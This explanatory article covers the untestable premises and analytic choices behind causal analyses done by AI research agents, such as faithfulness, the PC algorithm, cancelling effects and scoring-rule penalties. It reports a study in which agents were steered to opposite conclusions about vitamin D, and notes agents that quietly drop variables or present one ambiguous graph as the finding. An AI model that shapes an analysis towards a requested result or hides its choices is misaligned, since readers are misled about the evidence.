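# Hidden Assumptions in Causal Analyses Run by AI Research Agents

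## Causal analysis by AI agents and the assumptions it needs

An AI research agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs code, reads the results and reports a conclusion. Companies and academic economists now give such agents causal questions, such as whether a new product keeps customers subscribed or whether a policy raises prices. Every answer to such a question depends on premises that no dataset can confirm and on choices that another competent analyst could have made differently. A hidden assumption is a premise or choice that affects the conclusion but is missing from the report.

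In a Netflix study, *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) examined whether a new kind of entertainment on the service, which they call Type X, makes members more likely to keep subscribing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, a plan that named the treatment (use of Type X during a set window), the outcome (retention two months later) and the background variables to adjust for, such as earlier viewing. The model ran a linear regression, a strategy the researchers call defensible, and returned a polished report. When the same model carried out the same plan inside oci-agent, a structured workflow the researchers built, the estimated effect was a quarter of the size of the first estimate.

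The plan had fixed the treatment, the outcome and the adjustment variables. The model still had to decide which members to include, whether a straight line adequately describes how retention varies with earlier viewing, and which members the final estimate should describe. It also had to assume that the listed variables capture every relevant difference between members who tried Type X and members who did not. An agent given only a table and the question "does A cause B?" also has to settle the rest of the plan.

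Choosing which members to include was the delicate part of the analysis. The first users of a new offering tend to be unusual. They may be heavy viewers or devoted fans of the underlying titles, and the vast majority of members had a very low estimated probability of using Type X. A regression on all members therefore has to extrapolate from a few users to many people who are quite unlike them. The oci-agent workflow drops members whose estimated probability is below 10% or above 90%, so its estimate describes only people who could plausibly have either used Type X or not. The exact cut-off made little difference, since the estimate was already stable with the limits at 0.5% and 99.5%. But the estimates with and without the dropped members describe different groups, and without an experiment it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between them is bias and how much is a real difference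 between the groups.

### Correlation, causation and causal graphs

Two variables correlate when the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. A causes B if changing only A, from outside, would change B. A correlation can be a very poor guide to a causal effect. Chou and colleagues reuse a well-known test case, the economist Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a US job-training programme. In a randomised experiment, the programme's estimated average effect on 1978 earnings was a gain of $1,794. When the experiment's control group is replaced with people from a general household survey, the PSID, the trainees appear to earn $15,205 less than the untrained. With another survey, the CPS, the shortfall is $8,498. The programme recruited people with poor job prospects, which lower earnings with or without training. Job prospects are therefore a confounder, meaning a common cause of two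 variables that makes them correlate even if neither causes the other.

Researchers draw such relations as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. In *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data*, a study of human immune cells, "directly" means that no other measured variable in the model stands between the two. Directness therefore depends on which variables the diagram includes, and adding an intermediate variable may turn a direct arrow into a path of two arrows.

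The causal Markov condition connects the diagram to data. It holds when each variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. For example, a thermostat's setting affects how fast butter softens only through the temperature of the room, so the setting adds no information about the butter for someone who already knows the temperature. The condition can fail when the diagram leaves out a common cause of two of its variables, so the basic form of the theory assumes that no such cause is missing.

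Three patterns of three variables make up all larger graphs.

| Pattern | Graph | A and C, ignoring B | A and C, holding B fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | dependent | independent |
| Fork | A ← B → C | dependent | independent |
| Collider | A → B ← C | independent | dependent |

The independences follow from the Markov condition, which says that the joint probability of the variables is a product of one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. The dependences need a further assumption, faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. For the chain, the product is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B). For the fork, it is P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B). These products are equal because P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B), so a fork could generate any dataset that a chain could. For the collider, the product is P(A) × P(C) × P(B | A, C). Summing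 over B leaves P(A) × P(C), so A and C are independent.

A collider, the common effect of two variables, is the least intuitive of the patterns. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and rings a bell if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses where the bell rang, the first coin is always heads when the second is tails and heads only half the time when the second is heads. Selecting on the common effect has made the coins correlated, although neither influences the other. An agent creates the same kind of correlation when it adjusts for a collider or keeps only the table rows that share a particular value of it.

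Because a collider produces a different statistical pattern from a chain or a fork, researchers can sometimes infer the direction of a causal arrow from observations alone. *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects* uses that difference to study icy bodies in the outer solar system, where nobody can run an experiment. Chains and forks produce the same pattern as each other, so the data can't distinguish them. Suppose an agent wants to estimate the effect of A on C, adjusts for B and finds no remaining association. The regression output would be the same for a fork or a chain. If B causes both A and C (a fork), the agent has removed a confounder and correctly found no effect. If A affects C through B (a chain), the effect is real, and adjusting for B has removed it from the estimate.

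### Finding a graph and measuring an effect

"Causal analysis" covers two tasks. One is causal discovery, which means inferring a causal graph, or part of one, from data. Interventions would reveal causal relations more directly, but they are often difficult or impossible, as *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) notes, so researchers rely on the statistical properties of observational data. Some methods test for independences like those in the table. Others search for the graph that scores best on fit and simplicity, and others use asymmetries in the noise. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) observes that stronger assumptions allow more informative conclusions, but that "no method is assumption-free". The output is often a set of graphs that imply the same independences, and a fluent write-up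 can easily present just one of them as the finding.

The task in the Netflix case is effect estimation, measuring how much changing one variable would change another. It usually starts from a causal graph, or from a less formal account that serves the same purpose, and has four steps.

The analyst first defines the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated for a stated population and comparison. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, the average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over the population. Averaging over only the people who took the treatment, or only those who might either have taken it or not, gives other estimands. These can differ substantially when the treatment works better for some people than for others.

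Identification comes next and is the hardest step. No one observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, so the analyst needs assumptions under which the estimand equals something computable from the observed data. Analysts usually assume that, among people with the same values of the adjustment variables X, who gets the treatment T is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it, and that each such group contains both treated and untreated people. Under these assumptions, the average treatment effect equals the average, over X, of E[Y | T=1, X] − E[Y | T=0, X]. A causal graph helps in choosing X. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* explains how the rules for chains, forks and colliders lead to the backdoor criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for finding variables whose adjustment identifies an effect. If the graph is wrong, the criterion can select the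 wrong variables.

The job-training figures show how wrong an estimate can be without a valid adjustment. A raw difference in earnings between trained and untrained people is the sum of the effect on the trained and the difference in what the two groups would have earned without training. For the PSID comparison, the sum is −$15,205. If the effect is $1,794, the difference without training must be −$16,999, which is more than nine times as large as the effect and of the opposite sign. A bigger survey would not remove this bias. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about engineers who compare versions of a language model, since judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

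Estimation uses a finite table of data to compute a number from the identified formula. The analyst can model the outcome, or model the probability of treatment and reweight people accordingly. Chou and colleagues combine the two in an estimator that converges to the right answer as the sample grows if either model is correct, but this does not guarantee accuracy in a sample of ordinary size. They tested their full workflow on copies of the job-training data, disguised so that the language model could not repeat the published answer from memory. The median error was 19% with the CPS comparison group and 52% with the PSID. When the same language model wrote its own analysis code, the error was not reliably smaller than the effect itself.

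Inference, the last step, attaches a standard error or confidence interval to the estimate. The interval accounts for sampling variation and assumes that the earlier steps were sound. The PSID difference would still be the wrong number even if its interval were narrow.

### What agents do in research today

The systems that now run whole causal studies mostly estimate effects. The largest public example is the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) of the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that APE generated 1,000 empirical economics papers between January and April 2026 on the effects of policies such as taxes, subsidies and regulations. According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), the agents fetch public data through APIs, run the econometrics and write the manuscript, and the project publishes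 everything, including failures. A language model then judges the papers in pairwise matches against each other and against human papers from leading journals. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, the 41 human papers in Zampa's sample averaged 1743 and the 981 AI papers averaged 1263. The comparison with leading journals is demanding, but the ratings reflect one model's preferences as much as the papers' quality.

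The economist Jason Furman built a similar system, Paperwright, in August 2026. Someone types a topic, often a single line, and Claude picks the question, gathers data, runs the analysis, puts the draft through simulated peer review and delivers a finished paper. Furman (2026), in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, warns that nobody has verified the results. One of the papers tests whether a US county's first data center raises retail electricity prices, and finds no detectable change in residential prices over the following six years. The request for that paper specified the comparison counties, a proxy for opening dates and the main estimators, so a person had already made several choices that a one-line request would have left to the agent.

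Other uses are narrower. Netflix has run more than 100 analyses a month through oci-agent since June 2026. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over the data and code behind 4,452 published articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. For causal discovery, Zheng and colleagues built causal-learn+, a platform that deliberately keeps the agent out of the search for a graph. They worry that an agent might quietly drop a variable, forbid an arrow because it goes against the literature, or give an ambiguous arrow a direction to make the graph easier to read.

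### Errors, choices and untestable premises

People use "hidden assumption" loosely to mean a plain error, a choice among defensible options, or a premise that no data can test. Errors are common in agents' work. An AI verifier checked 1,000 APE papers and found at least one severe error in 842 of them, according to a passage from The Economist quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). But someone with the data and the code can determine whether a paper contains an error, and the checking is improving fast. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the best verifier of July 2026 caught 99% of errors in papers that contained a single one, though it performed worse when a paper had several. Strictly speaking, hidden assumptions are only the untestable premises and the defensible choices, which would remain even if a verifier caught every error.

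Agents have to make analytic choices because "a scientific question rarely determines a unique analysis" (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 2026). In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that higher vitamin D goes with fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded. One used the survey's sampling weights and adjusted for a long list of variables; the other's prompt called for no weights and adjustment for little more than age and sex. The first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a 27-point depression scale per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% interval, −0.05 to +0.06, includes that estimate, so the demonstration is weaker than it looks. Still, someone who read only one write-up would have reached a different conclusion about vitamin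 D than someone who read only the other. The line between a choice and an error is also not always clear, since many statisticians would consider ignoring the weights a mistake.

Most of the untestable assumptions concern identification. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) uses the term "silent failures" for analyses whose code runs without errors but whose causal assumptions are invalid. One of its examples is parallel trends, the assumption that outcomes in treated and untreated places would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Furman's data-center paper depends on an assumption of this kind. An agent can check whether electricity prices in the treated and untreated counties moved together before the first data center opened, and if they did not, that would be evidence against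 the assumption. It cannot check how prices in the treated counties would have changed afterwards without a data center, because no price record contains that information.

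## The faithfulness assumption and how it can mislead

Parallel trends is an assumption for measuring an effect, but an agent that infers a causal graph needs an untestable assumption even to decide which variables affect each other. The Markov condition is not enough, because it allows the data to contain independences that the graph does not imply. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it is compatible with any data. Zhang and Spirtes point out in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that someone who assumes only the Markov condition can infer nothing from finding that two variables are independent.

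Faithfulness fills this gap. Let I(G) be the set of independences that a graph G implies, including those that appear only when other variables are held fixed, and let I(P) be the set that holds in the population. Under the Markov condition, I(G) is contained in I(P). Faithfulness is the assumption that the two sets are equal, so every independence in the population follows from the graph, not from effects that cancel. Under faithfulness, if X and Z are independent, neither directly causes the other. According to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), methods that test for independences and traditional methods that score graphs both typically rely on this assumption.

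### How the PC algorithm works

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the standard method based on independence tests. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) describes its main loop. PC starts with a line between every pair of variables. It tests each pair for independence and removes the line if it detects no dependence. It then retests the pairs that are still connected while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on until no variable has enough neighbours left. Each time it removes a line, it records the variables it was holding fixed as that pair's separating set, which may be empty.

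PC uses colliders to work out which way the arrows point. Suppose lines join A to B and B to C, but PC has removed the line between A and C. If the variables form a chain or a fork, B must be in the separating set for A and C, because holding B fixed blocks the path between them. If they form a collider, B can't be in the set, because holding it fixed would open the path. PC therefore draws A → B ← C whenever B is missing from the separating set. It then adds any arrows needed to avoid loops and extra colliders, and leaves the other lines without a direction.

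With unlimited data, PC finds the right set of graphs if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, the true graph has no loops and the data include every common cause. With limited data, the order of the tests can change the result, because mistakenly removing an edge changes a variable's list of neighbours, which PC uses to decide which tests to run next.

### When two effects cancel

Suppose a company's advertising (X) raises its sales (Y), and sales raise profit (Z), but advertising also costs money:

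Y = 0.8X + noise

Z = 0.5Y − 0.4X + noise

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, scaled so that each variable has a variance of 1. Advertising's effect on profit through sales is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its direct effect is −0.4. The total is zero, so advertising and profit are uncorrelated even though advertising affects profit in two ways. The table gives the correlations for this case and for a version with a direct effect of −0.35.

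| Pair | Direct effect −0.4 | Direct effect −0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| X and Z | 0 | 0.05 |
| Y and Z | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| X and Y, holding Z fixed | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Y and Z, holding X fixed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| X and Z, holding Y fixed | −0.24 | −0.22 |

When the cancellation is exact, PC removes the line between X and Z in its first round of tests and records an empty separating set. It keeps the other two lines after all its tests. Since Y is not in the separating set, PC reports X → Y ← Z. This graph omits the arrow from advertising to profit and reverses the arrow from sales to profit. It therefore implies that raising sales by some means other than advertising would not change profit, when in the true system each extra unit of sales would raise profit by half a unit.

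A larger sample would not correct the mistake, because a system with the reported graph could produce exactly the same data. If X and Z were independent, each with variance 1, and Y were 0.8X + 0.18Z plus noise with a variance of about 0.33, every correlation in the middle column would be the same. With Gaussian variables, the correlations and variances determine everything else about the distribution except the averages. (If the noise is not Gaussian, methods that use its shape can sometimes tell the two systems apart.)

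Scoring the graphs doesn't help either. The true graph has three arrows and the false one has two, and under exact cancellation both fit the population perfectly. In a sample, the third arrow improves the fit only by capturing chance variation. A score with a large enough penalty for each arrow, such as the widely used BIC, will therefore usually rank the false graph higher, and more reliably so as the sample grows. Some penalised-likelihood methods have guarantees that don't require the strong form of faithfulness that PC needs. But Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, note that these guarantees require a different condition, and that the two conditions are hard to compare.

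### Near-cancellation and the significance threshold

If the direct effect is −0.35, faithfulness holds and PC would be right with unlimited data, but the correlation between X and Z is only 0.05. The test statistic for a small correlation r in a sample of n observations is roughly r√n, and it must exceed 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With about 1,540 observations, the expected statistic is 1.96 and the test would still miss the correlation half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,140 observations.

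The significance threshold is thus a second choice that a reader may never see. With 2,000 observations, the expected statistic is 2.24, which is above the 5% threshold of 1.96 but below the 1% threshold of 2.58. An agent that uses the 5% threshold will more often than not keep all three lines. PC then leaves them all undirected, which is correct because no loop-free way of directing a complete triangle implies any independences, so independence tests can't distinguish between the possible directions. An agent that uses the 1% threshold will more often than not drop the line between X and Z and report the false collider. The stricter threshold therefore tends to produce a more definite but wrong graph, and a reader who sees only the arrows might well take them as a sign of stronger evidence.

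Real analyses can be just as fragile. In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) ran PC at the 1% level on data from two releases of the same software project. In the graph for the later release, the number of lines of code caused bugs. In the graph for the earlier one, bugs caused lines of code through an intermediate variable. They also compared randomly chosen pairs of discovery methods on the same data 100 times. In the median comparison, only a quarter of the arrows that appeared in either graph appeared in both. Near-cancellation could cause such instability, but so could small samples, missing common causes and differences between the methods, and the study does not separate these explanations.

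### How often faithfulness fails

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. In the advertising example, the direct effect would have to equal exactly −(0.8 × 0.5). The combinations of the three coefficients that cancel form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume, so coefficients drawn from any smooth distribution have zero probability of landing on it.

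Unlike exact cancellation, near-cancellation has a nonzero probability, because the region close to the surface has volume. Uhler and colleagues used simulation to measure how often it happens. They generated random graphs, drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1, and checked every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero, including those that hold other variables fixed. Among graphs of 10 variables with an average of two neighbours each, nearly all had at least one such correlation below 0.1, about 90% had one below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001. By the arithmetic above, detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 38,000 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes nearly 4 million.

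These figures overstate the danger somewhat. A graph counts as a failure if just one of thousands of correlations is tiny, and PC doesn't compute them all. But when Uhler and colleagues counted only correlations between directly linked variables, and limited how many other variables could be held fixed, the proportion of failures fell only slightly. Some failures also come from weak arrows, which an analyst might not mind missing. Excluding weak arrows greatly reduced failures in graphs where only one path connects any two variables, but made hardly any difference in graphs with many overlapping paths, where strong effects can also cancel.

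Both the zero-probability argument and these simulations depend on how the coefficients arise. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that in living things they don't arise at random. She compares cancelling systems to rational numbers, which have zero probability in a random draw from the number line but come up constantly because people don't pick numbers that way. Her main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness changes with the tides. The slugs seal off their bodies and run two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells. Together, these mechanisms keep the internal salt level steady across a wide range of conditions. External salt affects internal salt in several ways, yet the two are independent over that range. Slugs with poorly balanced mechanisms tended to die, so evolution selected for cancellation.

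Businesses and governments also aim for balance. A company that raises its advertising until a further pound brings in no extra profit is deliberately pushing the total effect in the example above towards zero. An agent with that company's data could easily conclude that advertising and profit are unrelated.

Even if real systems never balance perfectly, Andersen argues that an imbalance smaller than the measurement error misleads an analyst just as much as a perfect balance would. So does an imbalance that disappears between measurements. If a process recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds and the instrument takes a reading every 500, the data will show no response. An experimenter who already knew the causal graph could design a test to expose the hidden effect, but the graph is what the experimenter is trying to find.

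Some near-violations don't need balanced coefficients. *When Dependence Disappears* describes predators that suppress the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological cycle, while the relationship has the opposite sign in the other phase. If the system spends equal time in both phases, data pooled over the whole cycle can show almost no dependence. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that self-regulating systems often violate faithfulness, but argues that they do so differently from cancelling paths. This worries him less, because models at different time scales can still represent such a system correctly. That is little help to an agent whose table records only one time scale. None of this work counts violations in real datasets, so it shows that they are plausible and hard to notice, but not how common they are.

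### Weaker versions of faithfulness

One response is to assume less. Ramsey and Spirtes (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, separate two parts of the assumption that PC uses. Adjacency-faithfulness is the assumption that directly linked variables are dependent whatever else is held fixed, and PC needs it when removing lines. Orientation-faithfulness concerns the colliders, chains and forks that PC uses to draw arrows. If adjacency-faithfulness holds, an analyst can use the data to test orientation-faithfulness. Their modified algorithm, conservative PC, runs this test and leaves an arrow's direction open if the test fails. In simulations it drew significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC and ran almost as fast.

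Zhang and Spirtes discuss a medical example that shows the kind of error the check can catch. Birth control pills raise the level of a blood-clotting chemical, which increases the risk of thrombosis. They also prevent pregnancy, which itself increases the risk. Suppose the two effects cancel, so that pills and thrombosis are independent. PC correctly draws no line between them, but it records an empty separating set, and its collider rule then produces contradictory arrows. The group of pills, chemical and thrombosis makes thrombosis a cause of the chemical, while the group of chemical, thrombosis and pregnancy makes it an effect. Conservative PC looks at other possible separating sets and finds that pills and thrombosis are also independent when both the chemical and pregnancy are held fixed. Since the chemical belongs to one separating set and not the other, the algorithm draws no arrows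 based on the first group. It still correctly concludes that the chemical and pregnancy both cause thrombosis.

If the agent deletes the column for the chemical, the pill's effect through the chemical becomes a direct arrow to thrombosis, and the graph becomes a triangle, as in the advertising example. Both PC and conservative PC would then report that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Pills and thrombosis are independent only when pregnancy is not held fixed, so the separating sets agree and the check passes. An agent that leaves out an intermediate variable to simplify its table can therefore make a detectable violation undetectable.

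Checks for faithfulness violations can fail within triangles. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) reports a theorem by Zhang and Spirtes that every other violation is detectable in principle, provided that faithfulness holds within triangles and no arrow in the true graph is superfluous. *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem* (Lin and Zhang, 2018) identifies the untestable part of faithfulness with Judea Pearl's minimality condition. A graph G violates this condition if some other graph implies all of G's independences and at least one more, and all of them hold in the population. The true advertising graph violates minimality because it implies no independences, while the false one implies that X and Z are independent, which they are.

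Other methods look for the sparsest graph, the one with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. This rule recovers the correct set of graphs from all four medical variables despite the cancellation, but it picks the false graph for the advertising data because that graph has fewer arrows than the true one.

Conservative PC can also miss causes that work only in combination. For example, a hallway light may have a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the light on or off. If people leave each switch up or down at random, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on. PC would remove every line in its first round and report that the switches have no effect. *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions* (Ramazi and Kalantari, 2026) shows that PC and its weakened-faithfulness variants can miss relations of this type,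 and proposes a new condition that covers them.

### Lin's defence of the standard practice

If no test can rule out the three-arrow graph, preferring the two-arrow one needs some other justification. *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice* (Hanti Lin, 2019) studies a case of the same form with three yes-or-no variables. Two systems produce identical data, but Y causes Z in the first and not in the second. Forcing Y to be 0 would raise the chance that Z is 0 from 30% to 62.5% in the first system and leave it at 30% in the second. Any method that has a high chance of being right about one system has an equally high chance of being wrong about the other. Every method must therefore fail in some cases, and the standard practice is to use methods that fail when effects cancel.

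Lin rejects the usual justification that the cases faithfulness rules out are a negligible fraction of the possibilities, because infinitely many other assumptions also rule out only a negligible fraction. These include contrived assumptions that would make a method choose the three-arrow graph for one particular set of cancelling coefficients. He asks instead for the best performance any method can achieve. With enough data, a method should find the truth in almost all cases under each graph. Wherever it succeeds, a single sample size should be enough for it to succeed in all sufficiently similar cases under the same graph.

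Lin proves that a method with both properties must fail in every case of exact cancellation. Suppose a method identified the three-arrow graph in one such case. It would then have to succeed in all similar three-arrow cases, including others that cancel exactly. Each cancelling case produces the same data as a two-arrow system, so the method would be wrong about a whole region of two-arrow systems, which is more than a negligible fraction. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (Lin and Zhang, 2020) extends the result to any fixed set of categorical variables.

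This argument is better than the appeal to probability zero, but it justifies acting as if faithfulness were true without giving any reason to believe that it is. Lin's "almost all" is also geometric and doesn't account for how often each case occurs. If Andersen is right that regulated systems cluster around exact cancellation, a biologist may care most about the cases that Lin's "almost all" leaves out. An agent could cite Lin to defend drawing X → Y ← Z, but a reader would still need to know that the arrow from Z to Y assumes no cancellation.

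### Using timing and interventions

Lin's result applies to data without experiments or information about timing. Timing alone would solve the advertising example. As Uhler and colleagues explain, if the analyst knows that X comes before Y and Y before Z, the only test needed for the arrow from X to Z is the one that holds Y fixed. The correlation between X and Z with Y held fixed is −0.24, so the expected test statistic reaches 1.96 with about 65 observations. An agent loses this protection if it ignores a date column or runs PC without specifying the order of events.

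Experiments can detect an effect even when another effect cancels it out. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) uses hard interventions, which set a variable's value and cut it off from its usual causes, as when a biologist knocks out a gene. The method first intervenes on each variable separately. Changing advertising would move sales but not profit, and changing sales would move profit. The method therefore treats advertising as a possible cause of profit, because advertising affects sales and sales affect profit. It then holds sales fixed and changes advertising. With the path through sales blocked, profit falls by 0.4 for each unit of advertising, so the method keeps the direct arrow from advertising to profit.

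The method still needs faithfulness, but in a much weaker form. It assumes only that intervening on one variable visibly affects another when a single path connects them, because then no other path can cancel the effect. In linear models, the version of this condition that allows for sampling error requires only that no arrow be too weak. If 10 arrows have strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is weaker than 0.01. Uhler and colleagues' comparable figure for ordinary faithfulness was about 90%.

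Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on simulated graphs with 10 variables and about 25 arrows. With strong interventions and no limit on how many variables they could set at once, the recovered graph had about four errors on average. When they built cancelling paths into the graphs, two methods that rely on independence tests made roughly 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the structure. The new method had an advantage because it could obtain extra experimental data, which the other two could not. It no longer did better when the interventions were weak. It also assumes that no common causes are missing, and an agent given only a finished table of observations cannot use it.

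## Scoring rules that choose between causal graphs

An agent with only a finished table of observations can search for the causal graph with the best score instead of running a series of independence tests. The scoring rule, the formula that ranks the graphs, weighs fit against simplicity because adding an arrow never makes the fit worse.

The most common rule is the Bayesian information criterion:

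BIC = log-likelihood − (k/2) log n

The log-likelihood measures fit and is the natural logarithm of the probability (for continuous variables, the probability density) of the observed data under the graph's best-fitting model. The second term is the penalty for complexity, where k is the number of parameters to estimate and n is the number of observations. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, each arrow adds one parameter, its coefficient. Higher scores are better in this version, but some software multiplies the formula by −2, which makes lower scores better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is the log-likelihood minus k, which is a lighter penalty than the second term here when n is greater than seven.

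AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data. BIC approximates the log probability of the data under a graph, averaged over the possible parameter values. Bellot, Zhang and Bareinboim warn in *Scores for Learning Discrete Causal Graphs with Unobserved Confounders* (2024) that this large-sample approximation can fail when a graph includes unmeasured common causes. BIC's penalty is too large for some of these graphs.

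### Searching through the graphs

Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) reports that exact methods can find the best-scoring graph for up to about 30 variables. Larger problems need a shortcut, and the classic one is greedy equivalence search (GES), which Christopher Meek proposed in 1997.

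GES starts with no arrows. It repeatedly makes the one-arrow addition that raises the score most, until no addition helps, and then removes arrows one at a time in the same way. At each step it works with a set of graphs that imply the same independences, since BIC gives them the same score. Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that with unlimited data a search of this kind finds the set of graphs whose independences match the population's exactly, if such a set exists. When effects cancel, that set may not contain the true graph.

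With limited data, GES can also get stuck at a graph that no single change improves but that is not the best overall. Kugler and colleagues point out that any method that proposes a graph can get the large-sample guarantee by also running GES and returning whichever graph scores higher. Even the best-scoring graph can be wrong. In their simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 observations, the graphs with the best BIC no longer matched the true graphs when the true graphs had many arrows. This is probably because when a variable has many direct causes, the separate contribution of each tends to be small.

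Scores can also tie. A chain of 50 variables belongs to a set of 50 graphs that all have the same BIC. When Kugler and colleagues ran a BIC-based search on such chains, it found the links. But they had to pick one graph from the tied set at random, so chance determined most of the arrow directions.

### How strong a link must be to count

In a linear-Gaussian model, adding an arrow from A to B raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) log(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation between A and B with B's other direct causes held fixed. A scoring rule keeps the arrow if this gain is larger than the penalty for one more parameter. With 1,000 observations, that penalty is 1 under AIC and half of log 1,000, or 3.45, under BIC. Some programs let the user multiply BIC's penalty by a constant, and doubling it gives 6.91.

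| Rule | Penalty for one arrow | Smallest r that counts | r = 0.06 (gain 1.80) | r = 0.10 (gain 5.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.00 | 0.045 | arrow | arrow |
| BIC | 3.45 | 0.083 | no arrow | arrow |
| BIC, doubled penalty | 6.91 | 0.117 | no arrow | no arrow |

Whether the graph includes a link with a correlation of 0.06 or 0.10 therefore depends on the rule. Rerunning the search with several penalties would show which arrows depend on that choice. The three thresholds correspond to significance levels of roughly 16%, 0.9% and 0.02%. Choosing between them is much like choosing the threshold for PC, but few readers would guess that "we used BIC" implies a significance level. The level also changes with sample size. At 100,000 observations, BIC's threshold is a correlation of 0.011, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.07%.

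Some AI systems use a rule like this to make the final choice between graphs. In *CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes adding, deleting or reversing an arrow, and the program accepts the change only if BIC improves. On a standard test network of 37 variables, the resulting graphs had about 18 errors on average, compared with 62 for the language model alone and 19 for the statistical method that supplied a starting graph. Most of the improvement over the language model alone could therefore have come from the starting graph.

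The penalty in that system is much heavier than in the table above, because the data are discrete and k counts the free entries in a full table of probabilities. If a variable with three values already has two three-valued causes, adding a third raises k from 18 to 54. With the study's 5,000 observations, this adds 153 to the penalty, compared with 4.3 for one linear coefficient. Peng and colleagues use this count even though they compute the log-likelihood with neural networks rather than probability tables. A weak but real cause could easily improve the log-likelihood by less than the added penalty and be left out of the graph.

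### The prior-strength setting in BDeu

For discrete data, a common alternative to BIC is BDeu (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform). It computes the average over parameter values that BIC only approximates. This requires a prior, which describes how plausible different parameter values were before the data came in. The analyst sets the prior's strength with a number α, called the equivalent sample size. The prior then acts like α earlier observations spread evenly over every combination of values.

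Suppose a variable has r possible values and its direct causes have q possible combinations of values. For each combination j, BDeu computes

Γ(α/q) / Γ(α/q + N_j) × ∏ₖ Γ(α/(qr) + N_jk) / Γ(α/(qr))

where N_jk is the number of rows in which the causes have combination j and the variable has value k, N_j is the total over k, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The graph's score is the product of these terms over all combinations and all variables. The imaginary observations never appear in the graph, but they affect how much each extra arrow costs.

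Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, measured how much α matters in 20 public datasets. They used exact search, so no differences came from a search getting stuck. On a yeast dataset with nine variables, changing α could produce any number of arrows from 0 to the maximum of 36. Covering that range took absurd values, from almost zero to 34,000, but ordinary values mattered too. When they tried each whole number from 1 to 10, only one dataset gave the same result every time, and the median dataset gave five different graphs. Graphs counted as different only if they implied different independences. Even with 32,561 rows, a census dataset gave 28, 29, 31 and 33 arrows when α was 2, 4, 8 and 16.

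In a breast cancer dataset, the best graph had 12 arrows at α = 1.00, 13 at 1.02 and 14 at 1.04. Silander and colleagues traced the first change to a single arrow. At 1.00, adding it raised the log score by 31.95 through better fit and lowered it by 32.04 through the penalty, a net change of −0.09. The graph without the arrow was therefore only about 1.1 times as probable as the graph with it. At 1.02, the two amounts were 31.90 and 31.88, which slightly favored adding the arrow. The main problem is reporting only one graph when two are almost equally probable.

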